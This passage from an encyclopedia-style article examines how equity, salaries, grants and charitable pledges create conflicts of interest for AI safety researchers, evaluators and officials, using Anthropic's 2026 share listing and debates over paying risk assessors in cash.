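# Financial stakes in AI companies among safety researchers, evaluators and officials

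## Who has money at stake in AI companies, and what a conflict of interest is

Financial stakes in AI companies are the shares, salaries, grants and other financial ties that link the people who judge the safety of advanced artificial intelligence to the companies that build it. The best known of these companies are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. They are called frontier developers because they build the most capable general AI models. Each employs safety staff, who study the models, test them for dangerous abilities and work to reduce the risks. Outside evaluators, such as the California nonprofit METR, run tests or review the developers' claims about risk. Public officials write the rules and decide when a government should step in.

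A safety researcher, evaluator or official may one day have to say that a model is too dangerous to release or to train further. Such a finding can cost the developer a great deal of money, and the person who makes it may also lose money. The sums involved became clear in November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market.

### Kinds of financial stake

Salary is the simplest kind of financial stake. A safety researcher at an AI company is paid by the company whose models they assess and loses that pay if they leave. The salary does not depend on the share price, so it stays the same if the company holds back a model for three months.

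Equity is shares in a company, or rights to obtain them, so its value follows the share price. Young technology companies often give employees a large part of their pay in this form. Equity usually vests, meaning that it becomes the employee's own over a set schedule. Suppose a new employee receives 4,000 shares that vest at 1,000 a year over four years. An employee who leaves after one year keeps 1,000 shares, subject to any exit agreement with the company, and forfeits the other 3,000. Unvested equity therefore gives employees a reason to stay, and to stay on good terms with whoever decides on dismissals. Vested equity remains a financial stake after they leave, so even a former employee who publicly denounces the company still gains when it does well.

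Some employees pledge equity to charity. They no longer stand to gain personally from that part, and a fall in its price doesn't lower their standard of living. But it does leave less money for the causes they chose, and a person who has spent years working out where a donation would do the most good may mind that more than having to live in a smaller house.

Outside evaluators can have a financial stake in a developer without owning shares in it. The developer may pay them a fee, give them a grant, or let them use its models free of charge. Free access is worth money to an organisation whose business is testing models, and the developer can withdraw it. A young evaluator on a nonprofit salary may well also hope to work for one of the companies they test, and need not disclose this on any form. The same is true of an official who expects to leave government in a year or two.

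Officials may also own AI shares outright. Many people own AI shares they didn't choose, through a pension or savings plan. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate that passive funds, which hold whatever shares are in a market index, could buy up to 30% of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of the year.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company says the trustees have no financial interest in it, but some of the directors do. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a column on the company's prospectus, lists non-founder directors among the shareholders who could sell on the first trading day.

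Grants for safety research can also come from wealth tied to AI companies. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Nonprofits in several fields are now preparing for gifts from Anthropic's newly rich employees. A safety charity that counts on such gifts has a financial reason to hope that Anthropic's share price doesn't fall.

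### The sums after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange, took place on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, which rose to $93.5 billion after the banks running it used their option to buy more shares. This was more than any previous IPO had raised. The company raised another $26 billion in a separate private sale.

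The price then swung widely. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30. On 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, below the offering price, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. They had made up the loss by 3 December, when they closed at a record, according to the German market report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026). The next morning they reached $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within minutes, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

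An employee's 100,000 shares were worth $8.3 million at the offering price, about $7.6 million at the lowest point and $12.4 million at the highest. The low and the high were ten days apart.

Published values for Anthropic vary with the date and with how shares are counted. The company has about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, worth roughly $1.1 trillion at the offering price and $1.6 trillion at the record close. A "fully diluted" count adds shares that people have yet to receive, such as through stock options. By that count, the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) gives about $1.76 trillion for the first day's close and closer to $1 trillion for late November.

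Each of the seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, NPR reported, and the company's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million per employee, though early staff tend to hold far more than recent recruits. If the $232 billion includes the founders' stakes, the average for everyone else is about $17 million, which is still far more than most people earn in a lifetime.

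Most of this wealth is still in unsold shares, and lock-up agreements bar shareholders from selling for a time after the listing. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first trading day. Further batches, only partly owned by staff, can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. A much larger batch of 1.7 billion shares, also only partly owned by staff, follows shortly after the company publishes its results for 2026. According to AsiaOne, many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Before then, a safety researcher at Anthropic who wants to end this financial interest has few options other than renouncing the equity. From spring, keeping the shares will be much more of a choice.

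Much of the money may go to charity. Anthropic's co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a portion worth $112 billion at the offering price. They would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each, so each would still have a very large personal stake. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, sees reasons to expect more of AI donors than of earlier ones, but told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own. Under terms that staff have described publicly, it donates three shares for each one an early employee gives, on up to half of their equity, and one for each one a later recruit gives, on up to a quarter. An early employee who gives away $1 million in shares can therefore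 send $4 million to a charity. The match also means that a donor's causes would lose more if the share price fell while the gift was still in shares.

OpenAI is still a private company. It filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the safety work ahead (Berkowitz and Phifer, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026). The window for a listing has moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026).

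OpenAI's employees have nonetheless turned a lot of equity into cash, mainly through sales that the company arranges. News broke in August 2026 that OpenAI had bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion. In earlier rounds, outside investors bought $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. These figures come from *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界. According to the same article, Anthropic's staff had a similar chance to sell earlier in 2026 and sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy. This may be because some of them expected a better price after the listing. If so, Anthropic's employees chose to keep part of the exposure they now have.

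### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is what the professional's role exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of research. The secondary interest is usually money. Doctors have to earn a living, and Thompson sees nothing wrong with that until the wish for income weighs more in a medical decision than it should.

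The US Institute of Medicine, which advises on health policy, adopted a close variant in *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), edited by Bernard Lo and Marilyn Field. The report defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a *risk* of undue influence on professional judgement or actions. Both changes help with AI. The word "risk" makes it clear that a conflict arises from someone's situation, whether or not the person gives way to it. Including actions covers cases where the person's judgement is sound, since a shareholder may recognise that a model is dangerous and still vote to release it.

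Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, described to NPR how something like this could happen at Anthropic. Suppose the company disagrees internally over whether to hold back a powerful model for more tests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has four seats on the board, but all seven co-founders together with a majority of the voting shareholders can dissolve the trust. Founders and employees who wanted the release could therefore together strip the trust of its power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as safety requires, saying, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure". The company may keep that promise, but on either definition the conflict still exists, because the influence remains even if the company resists it.

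Conflicts also come in degrees. Thompson asks how likely undue influence is, which depends on the size of the secondary interest, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. Thompson also asks how much harm a bad judgement would do, which depends on what is at stake, how many people it affects and whether anyone checks the work. An official who has $200,000 in an index fund, 1% of it in Anthropic, and a safety researcher who owns $10 million of Anthropic shares both have a conflict in the strict sense, but the official's is minor and the researcher's is serious. If Anthropic's share price falls by a tenth, the official loses $200 and the researcher $1 million. The researcher also works for the company every day and has a lot of discretion, because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model must be before its developer should stop.

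Bias is an actual distortion of judgement. A conflict of interest makes it more likely but does not prove it. Suppose two people test the same new model for its ability to help with a biological weapon. One has a conflict because they own $5 million of the developer's shares, but they judge the evidence without bias, find it worrying and rightly recommend a delay. The other has no tie to the company but is biased, because they tested last year's model, found it harmless, and read every ambiguous result from the new one in that light. Outsiders can see only the shares, which is the main reason rules deal with people's holdings and not their motives.

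### Two worries and four views

Financial stakes in AI companies raise two worries. The first is distorted judgement. The second is complicity, which means bearing some moral responsibility for a wrong committed mainly by someone else, because of one's own part in it. Philosophers disagree about what that part has to be. If a company recklessly endangers the public, the people who work for it or own it may share the blame, even if every judgement they made was sound.

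People who worry about AI risk are debating this question. More than a hundred protesters stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company over safety in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replies that it has tried to make developers compete on safety and remains true to that aim. If Adler's acquaintances are right, an employee with clear judgment and no shares still bears some responsibility for that danger.

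The two worries call for different remedies. A safety researcher paid in cash instead of shares has no stake in how their verdict affects the share price, but still works for the company and lives on its money. Resigning ends the researcher's part in what the company does from then on, but vested shares can still bias the judgement of someone who keeps them and goes on to advise a government.

There are four recurring views on what to do. Some critics want developers to pay the people who assess risk in cash rather than equity, so that nobody who approves a model has a share in the profits. Some employees who hold equity reply that it sways them very little, much less than their friends and colleagues do, and that they can do a lot of good by giving the money away. A third group would allow financial ties but require people to disclose their holdings, recuse themselves from particular decisions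 and, where the stake is too large for either measure to be enough, divest. Others think none of this solves the main problem, because people who believe a company is endangering everyone should not work there on any terms.

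## The case for paying risk assessors in cash instead of shares

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued for cash pay in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short post on the forum LessWrong in September 2024. Scholl had raised the matter that April with Holden Karnofsky, who had helped run the safety funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked about turning the equity into cash. Karnofsky answered in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that Amodei did not plan to sell all of it.

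Scholl's argument in the September post has four steps:

1. AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release.
2. This equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models.
3. So the people whose job is to raise the alarm risk losing huge sums of money by raising it.
4. The companies could avoid this conflict of interest by paying those people in cash.

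The claim about pay holds up well. When Scholl wrote, job listings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered equity to safety staff. Anthropic's employees hold their $232 billion in options and restricted stock units (promises of shares that vest over time), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). About $85 billion of this was in restricted stock units, whose holders still had to stay at the company for some time to receive the shares.

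It is much less clear how much value the equity would lose. Anthropic told investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also said that its duties to the public might affect the value of their shares. These statements support the direction of Scholl's claim but give no figure. A month's delay might barely affect the share price, while a permanent halt could eliminate most of the shares' value. Google DeepMind's staff would lose proportionately less, because they receive shares in Alphabet, which also earns a great deal from search advertising.

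Companies sometimes heed warnings. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model and delayed its wider release (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The pause does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much. In late October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) listed Astra's quality among the reasons Anthropic had lost ground to its rivals. Many of the people who decided on the pause presumably held OpenAI equity. But the company had written down a threshold in advance, and a recent security incident had made the danger hard to dismiss, whereas most judgements about AI risk are less clear-cut.

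### Scholl's question to Joe Carlsmith

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race to build it. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or absorb a fall in its shares, but recognised that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

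Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl considered it a basic precaution for anyone taking such a job to make sure they won't lose huge sums if they conclude that further training or release is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but decided to accept the shares for now, partly because of the good the money could do.

Another commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* doubted that anyone whose judgement could be swayed by equity was right for the job, given that human survival was at stake. I think Scholl's reply is stronger than anything in the original post.

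AI risk is so hard to measure that it will rarely be obvious that survival is at stake or that a particular step would help. Scholl wrote that in such conditions "even honorable humans tend to be vulnerable to rationalization".

Suppose a developer tests whether a model helps untrained people plan a biological attack. Twenty volunteers with the model complete 45% of the steps, and twenty with only a search engine complete 35%. With groups this small, the gap could be due to chance. A researcher can call the result inconclusive and let the release go ahead, or ask for a trial with 200 people that would delay the release by six weeks. Either choice is defensible. A researcher with $2 million in shares may sincerely prefer to call the result inconclusive, and nobody, including the researcher, can tell whether the shares influenced that judgment.

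### What a warning costs the person who gives it

A rough estimate of the cost multiplies three numbers:

Expected personal loss = value of holding × fall in share price if the company heeds the warning × chance that this person's warning decides the matter

Suppose a junior researcher at Anthropic has $2 million in shares and is one of many people reviewing a model. If holding the model back would lower the share price by 10%, and the researcher's report has a 1% chance of deciding the matter, the expected loss is $2 million × 0.10 × 0.01, or $2,000. That is about a day's pay at $550,000 a year, which a commenter in the Carlsmith discussion gave as Anthropic's usual offer to mid-level engineers and researchers.

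An executive has far more to lose. If a co-founder holds $20 billion in shares and has a 30% chance of deciding the matter, the same 10% fall means an expected loss of $600 million. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares are not legally binding. If the co-founder honors the pledge, charities would bear $480 million of the expected loss and the co-founder $120 million.

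| Person | Holding | Fall in price | Chance of deciding | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher, one of many reviewers | $2 million | 10% | 1% | $2,000 |
| Junior researcher who ran the crucial test | $2 million | 10% | 50% | $100,000 |
| Co-founder, all shares | $20 billion | 10% | 30% | $600 million |
| Co-founder, only the fifth not pledged | $4 billion | 10% | 30% | $120 million |

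Apart from the co-founders' holdings, these inputs are illustrative. A 10% fall is small compared with the swings in Anthropic's share price after the listing. The result depends heavily on the person's chance of deciding the matter, which is also why shares in one's own employer create a sharper conflict than shares in other AI companies. Carlsmith, who also owned shares in other AI companies, noted that someone with influence over a company's safety decisions can affect the value of that company's shares much more directly than the value of other companies' shares.

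Bias need not follow expected loss, however, since hardly anyone calculates it before deciding how to word a report. The junior researcher may think about the $2 million, which could buy a house and end their money worries, rather than the $2,000. The co-founder would still be a billionaire after any likely fall, and may be swayed more by pride in the company. Even a small stake might affect someone's judgement by making the company feel like theirs, and experiments with paid experts are somewhat relevant to this possibility. The estimate is a better guide to temptation, because it shows roughly how much someone who already knows that a model is dangerous stands to gain by keeping quiet.

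### Less bias and visible independence

Giving up equity may reduce a risk assessor's bias, and it also shows outsiders that the assessor has no shares to protect. Either benefit can occur without the other. An employee who privately decides to give all their shares to charity may judge more clearly, but a senator reading their report still sees a shareholder. Refusing equity won't improve the judgment of a researcher whom money never swayed, but it gives the senator one less reason to doubt the report.

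An Anthropic employee in the Carlsmith discussion had considered giving up all their equity, mainly to be visibly independent, but expected this to make little difference to their decisions. Another commenter cared more about Carlsmith refusing equity than about the employee refusing it, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to end up in a role where public trust mattered. Outsiders struggle to tell what benefits an AI company, and many dismiss its warnings about extinction as marketing. A researcher with no shares can at least answer that hype won't make them richer. Defenders of equity reply that a warning is more persuasive when it costs the speaker money.

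Anthropic already applies this principle to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested" (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But the trustees must rely on staff who own shares for much of what they know about the models' dangers.

### Practical objections

Young companies often pay in shares because they are short of cash, but Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count. If it employed 300 risk assessors and replaced $1 million of equity a year for each of them with cash, it would spend $300 million a year, less than a quarter of 1% of that sum. Extending the policy to all staff would be much harder, because buying out their $85 billion of restricted stock units would use about two thirds of the cash.

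Keeping pay level with other staff is more difficult, because shares in a fast-growing company can end up worth many times the cash they replace. Anthropic valued the stock and options it granted Dario and Daniela Amodei in 2025 at about $13 million, and Gerut calculates that they would be worth about $330 million, roughly 25 times as much, if the company were valued at $2 trillion. Carlsmith worried that if safety staff earned much less than colleagues who make models more capable, strong researchers who care about both safety and money would choose capabilities work. A developer could top up the cash whenever the share price rose, but that would bring back the conflict of interest. It could also pay a fixed premium from the start, but it would have to guess how fast the company will grow.

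It is also hard to say who counts as a risk assessor. Scholl's main examples were company leaders, safety staff and the people who attack models to find their weaknesses. Including leaders is important because a developer that pays its testers in cash but leaves its chief executive with $20 billion in shares may get more honest warnings without becoming more willing to act on them. Cash pay can't fix this for founders, who already own their shares and would have to sell them or give them away. Other cases are less clear. Scholl counted Carlsmith's work on Claude's character as evaluation, but an engineer who isn't on any safety team may be the first to notice a danger. And an engineer who moves to the testing team still owns the shares that vested over earlier years.

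People who receive only cash still depend on their employer and, as Carlsmith pointed out, may avoid causing trouble to protect their salary. Suppose a warning raises the junior researcher's risk of dismissal by five percentage points, and $1.5 million of their $2 million in shares has yet to vest. The expected loss from dismissal is $75,000, compared with $2,000 from a lower share price. Paying the same amount in cash over the same years would barely help, because dismissal would then cost them $1.5 million in future pay. For junior staff, protection against dismissal may matter more than the form of their pay. Cash pay makes the most difference for senior people who have large holdings and substantial influence over releases.

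### Shares that pay out only if AI goes well

Another proposal, from the discussion of Scholl's post, is "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that was safely making life much better. Companies have tied shares to distant outcomes before. According to Gerut, SpaceX granted Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, one of which depends partly on a human colony on Mars.

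Suppose windfall shares would pay a researcher $10 million if AI goes well. The researcher thinks the chance of this is 80% if the company releases a model now and 90% if it waits six months. Waiting raises the expected payout from $8 million to $9 million, so the researcher gains by recommending a delay. The shares create this incentive only if the payout depends on how AI goes for the world. If it depends on the company's success, the researcher loses money when the company stops and a rival carries on.

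The harder problem is deciding whether AI has made the world better. People may disagree about that for decades, whereas anyone can check whether there is a colony on Mars. A company that answered the question itself would also have a strong incentive to say yes. A more drastic variant would pay assessors nothing until events proved them right, and then award a large prize. That would exclude anyone without savings. It would also fail to reward many of the most useful warnings, because when a company heeds a warning and no disaster follows, it may never find out whether the warning was right.

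As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have adopted cash-only pay or windfall equity for the people who judge its risks. Equity awards to Anthropic's top leaders have grown. In February 2026, the company gave Dario and Daniela Amodei about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units each, and in July it added 537,000 units each. Gerut estimates that these grants are worth about $505 million per person at a $2 trillion valuation. The units vest over several years, provided the Amodeis stay.

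## The case that shares do little harm and some good

Drake Thomas was the Anthropic employee who had thought about giving up all their equity to make their independence visible. Thomas works on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and so isn't one of the risk assessors Scholl mainly had in mind. But in the November 2025 discussion of Carlsmith's move, Thomas frankly defended keeping the shares, arguing that they barely affect Thomas's decisions and that the good the money can do is worth the remaining risk.

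The evidence for the first claim was mostly personal. Thomas could not recall ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside Anthropic for something that would cost the company money. Pledging half of them to charity had felt easy. Thomas also reasoned that someone motivated mainly by money would put much more effort into reducing their taxes than Thomas did.

Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions, so not thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. Thomas accepted that this was a risk and that outsiders should find it plausible, but still felt sure that equity was a tiny part of the pressure on their judgement. Thomas added that readers were free not to believe this.

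The reply is hard to answer because Thomas can remember the costly proposals they made, but an unnoticed influence would mostly affect proposals they never made, because a doubt about the evidence seemed slightly more convincing than it should have. Thomas described a similar process in other people in a separate comment on how Anthropic might fail in its mission. Thomas thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic's leaders were deceiving the staff, and much more plausible that well-meaning leaders would report things selectively, in ways that "don't feel internally like deception". The point about taxes is better evidence because it concerns behaviour rather than introspection, but plenty of people who care about money put off their tax planning.

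Thomas also thinks that equity biases people far less than other things do, such as friends and colleagues, a secure job with high status, the fear of hurting someone's feelings and the pleasure of being among those in the know. Thomas estimates that choosing whether to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily matters ten times as much as equity. Carlsmith similarly worried that Anthropic might be an echo chamber, and planned to stay in touch with people who held different views on AI.

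Even if the estimate, which is a guess, is right, it could support the opposite conclusion. One commenter argued for refusing the shares and also making an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of friends. The influence of shares is easier to remove than that of friends, because a company can change how it pays someone by amending a contract. The two influences also overlap. If a researcher discusses a delay over lunch with ten colleagues who each hold $2 million in shares, the social pressure comes from people with a combined $20 million at stake.

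### Carlsmith's reasons for accepting equity

Carlsmith conceded more in his reply to Scholl. He agreed that shares could distort people's judgement or give them a reason to act against it, especially if they lead the company, and that refusing equity would solve much of this problem.

Carlsmith weighed this against what the money could do. He thought many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, should be glad on balance that some Anthropic employees, including leaders and safety staff, accepted equity. That depends on how much they end up giving and to whom. He also said openly that he wanted some of the money for himself and that this counted among his reasons. It would let him change careers or pay for his own projects, help his family, perhaps raise children, and keep a reserve for an uncertain future.

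He was also unsure which general rule he would be promoting if he refused, and separated four policies:

1. Nobody at a frontier developer holds equity, and everyone receives cash.
2. Only safety staff receive cash, and their total pay stays level with that of other staff.
3. Safety staff simply earn much less than other staff.
4. Companies change nothing, but safety staff come under informal pressure to give up their equity and take a very large pay cut.

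The first two options would remove the shares without making safety work badly paid. Under the others, safety staff give up pay to be independent. Since neither of the first two is on offer, a researcher who turns down shares today is in effect following the fourth. A researcher can therefore support Scholl's proposal as company policy and still doubt that they should turn down shares on their own.

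Carlsmith planned to give up the equity later if his role, the state of AI or his view of the drawbacks changed enough to justify it. This plan is weak because the person with the conflict decides when to end it, and ending it can become more expensive. A funding round in February 2026 valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). At the record close in December, the company was worth about $1.6 trillion. Even allowing for newly issued shares, a holding worth $1 million in February was worth more than $3 million by then. A researcher who couldn't bring themselves to refuse $1 million will probably find it harder to give up $3 million.

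### What a pledge to charity changes

Thomas has made a legally binding pledge of half their equity, the most that Anthropic's matching scheme covers, and expects to give away most of the rest. Suppose an early employee with $10 million in shares also pledges half. With the three-for-one match, charities are due to receive $20 million and the employee keeps $5 million. If the share price then falls by 10%, the employee loses $500,000 instead of $1 million, while the charities lose $2 million. The pledge halves the employee's personal stake but, with the match, raises the total amount that depends on the share price from $10 million to $25 million.

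Thomas agreed that pledged money is still a source of bias, but argued that their own shares added very little to it, because many colleagues want to support the same causes and together hold vastly more equity. Someone who cares about those causes would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if they owned no shares. The example fits this argument, since its $20 million is less than 0.02% of the co-founders' $112 billion pledge.

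This is a good objection to cash pay as a complete remedy, because a researcher without shares would still want their favourite charities to receive the money. But it also implies that the conflict of interest is wider than Scholl suggested, since it includes even people who have never worked for Anthropic if they favour the same charities as its employees.

An altruistic stake differs from a personal one in that the donor also cares about the people whom a dangerous model might harm. Whether that is enough to protect their judgement depends on how many lives the donations would save and how many a delay would save. Suppose a good charity can save a life for $5,000, and that delaying a model's release would permanently lower Anthropic's share price by 10%. The causes that the co-founders support would lose $11.2 billion, enough to save about 2.2 million lives. If the delay reduced the chance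 of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8 million lives on average, counting only people alive today, and the donor should want the delay. If it reduced the chance by only 0.01 points, it would save 800,000, and the donor should want the release.

When a risk is this hard to measure, a donor who leans slightly towards a lower estimate can recommend the release and sincerely believe that this saves lives. In one respect this is worse than a personal stake, because a researcher who would be ashamed to release a model to pay for a bigger house may feel no shame if the money pays for malaria nets.

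The stake ends only when the charity sells the shares. A pledge also limits how the donor can use the money. Thomas came to think that pledging half to charity may have been a mistake, because political donations might do more good even without the tax relief and the match.

### Charities that expect the money

Gifts to AI safety raise a problem that gifts to global health do not, because AI safety nonprofits may have to judge whether a donor's company has built a safe model. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. The new version recommends that developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has pointed out that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might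 do these reviews.

METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but Transformer found that several other safety nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, had no published policy on gifts from developers' staff. Epoch AI, which tracks what AI models can do, accepts money from the companies themselves.

The sums could be very large for such a small field. If 1% of the co-founders' pledged shares went to AI safety, the field would receive more than $1.1 billion at the offering price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to AsiaOne.

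Donors could influence the field without threatening anyone. A charity may soften its criticism of Anthropic because it hopes for a gift, even if the donor would have welcomed the criticism. Donors also choose whom to fund. People who work at a frontier developer tend to think it is worth trying to make frontier models safe, so they may fund model testing and technical research and give little to groups that want to halt development. Transformer expected this pattern and thought PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, was unlikely to receive much. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US organisation, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The accusation is hard to test, because a funder that thought such campaigns ineffective would also refuse. Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it too has a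 stake in the dispute.

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, has criticised effective altruism, but he told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic about Anthropic's employees spending money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. Both points seem right. The donation argument is a strong reason to keep equity if the money goes to causes outside AI, but a weaker one if it funds the people who are supposed to check the company.

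### Warnings that cost the speaker money

The argument that a warning is more persuasive when it costs the speaker money may be strongest inside the company. An employee who calls for a delay that would lower the value of everyone's shares, including their own, is harder for colleagues to dismiss than one who has nothing to lose.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the warnings that shareholders don't give. Suppose assessors without shares correctly flag 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. Shares make people more reluctant to speak, so assessors who hold them flag 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. An outsider initially thinks a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe.

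| | Assessors without shares | Assessors with shares |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings per 100 dangerous models | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms per 100 safe models | 20 | 5 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 80% | 89% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 20% | 39% |

These rates are invented, but they show the trade-off. A warning from a shareholder is more convincing than one from someone without shares, but the public receives half as many warnings about dangerous models from shareholders, so their silence is no longer strong evidence that a model is safe. A company deciding whether to release a model may need reliable evidence of safety more than it needs slightly more convincing warnings.

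### Serving staff who have spoken out

In September 2026, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares, reportedly as early as mid-October, several current employees spoke publicly about the dangers of AI. When Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) act as intended, and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Both statements appear in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

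Both presumably hold equity, though news reports gave no figures. If so, they are evidence against the simple view that shares keep people quiet. Hubinger had earlier acknowledged that an employee's praise may carry less weight, adding to a forum comment that called Anthropic "very good": "but I work at Anthropic, so take that as you will". Readers can reasonably discount the praise and take the warning more seriously.

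It is less clear how much the warning put at risk. Hubinger considered the danger from current models low, as Maxwell reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026), and believed that Anthropic was doing its best. Neither view implied that the company should withdraw a product or delay a release. A researcher who reports that next month's model is too dangerous to sell threatens revenue much more directly than one who warns about superintelligence in the coming decade. Some people also suspected that the warning was a publicity stunt. The commentator Nathan Calvin argued that it was not marketing for the listing, according to 华尔街见闻's *浏览破亿！Anthropic对齐负责人亲认：十年内AI灭绝人类概率超10%* (2026).

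In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. Signing such a letter is less risky than giving a warning alone, because an employer can't easily punish hundreds of people at once. A slowdown that applied to every company might also leave each one's competitive position unchanged.

Some researchers can risk dissenting because they are rich and hard to replace. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that pay packages for the most sought-after people have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and that their scarcity gives them great leverage over their employers. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an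 auditing bill in California. OpenAI said it ultimately based its positions on what it saw in its own technology.

Wealth can make people more independent, as Carlsmith hoped it would for him. But cash savings do this better than shares, and a researcher with scarce skills would have the same leverage on a cash salary. Employers also limit how much dissent they accept. When OpenAI fired three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, Curi took it as a sign of such a limit.

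### Political donations by staff

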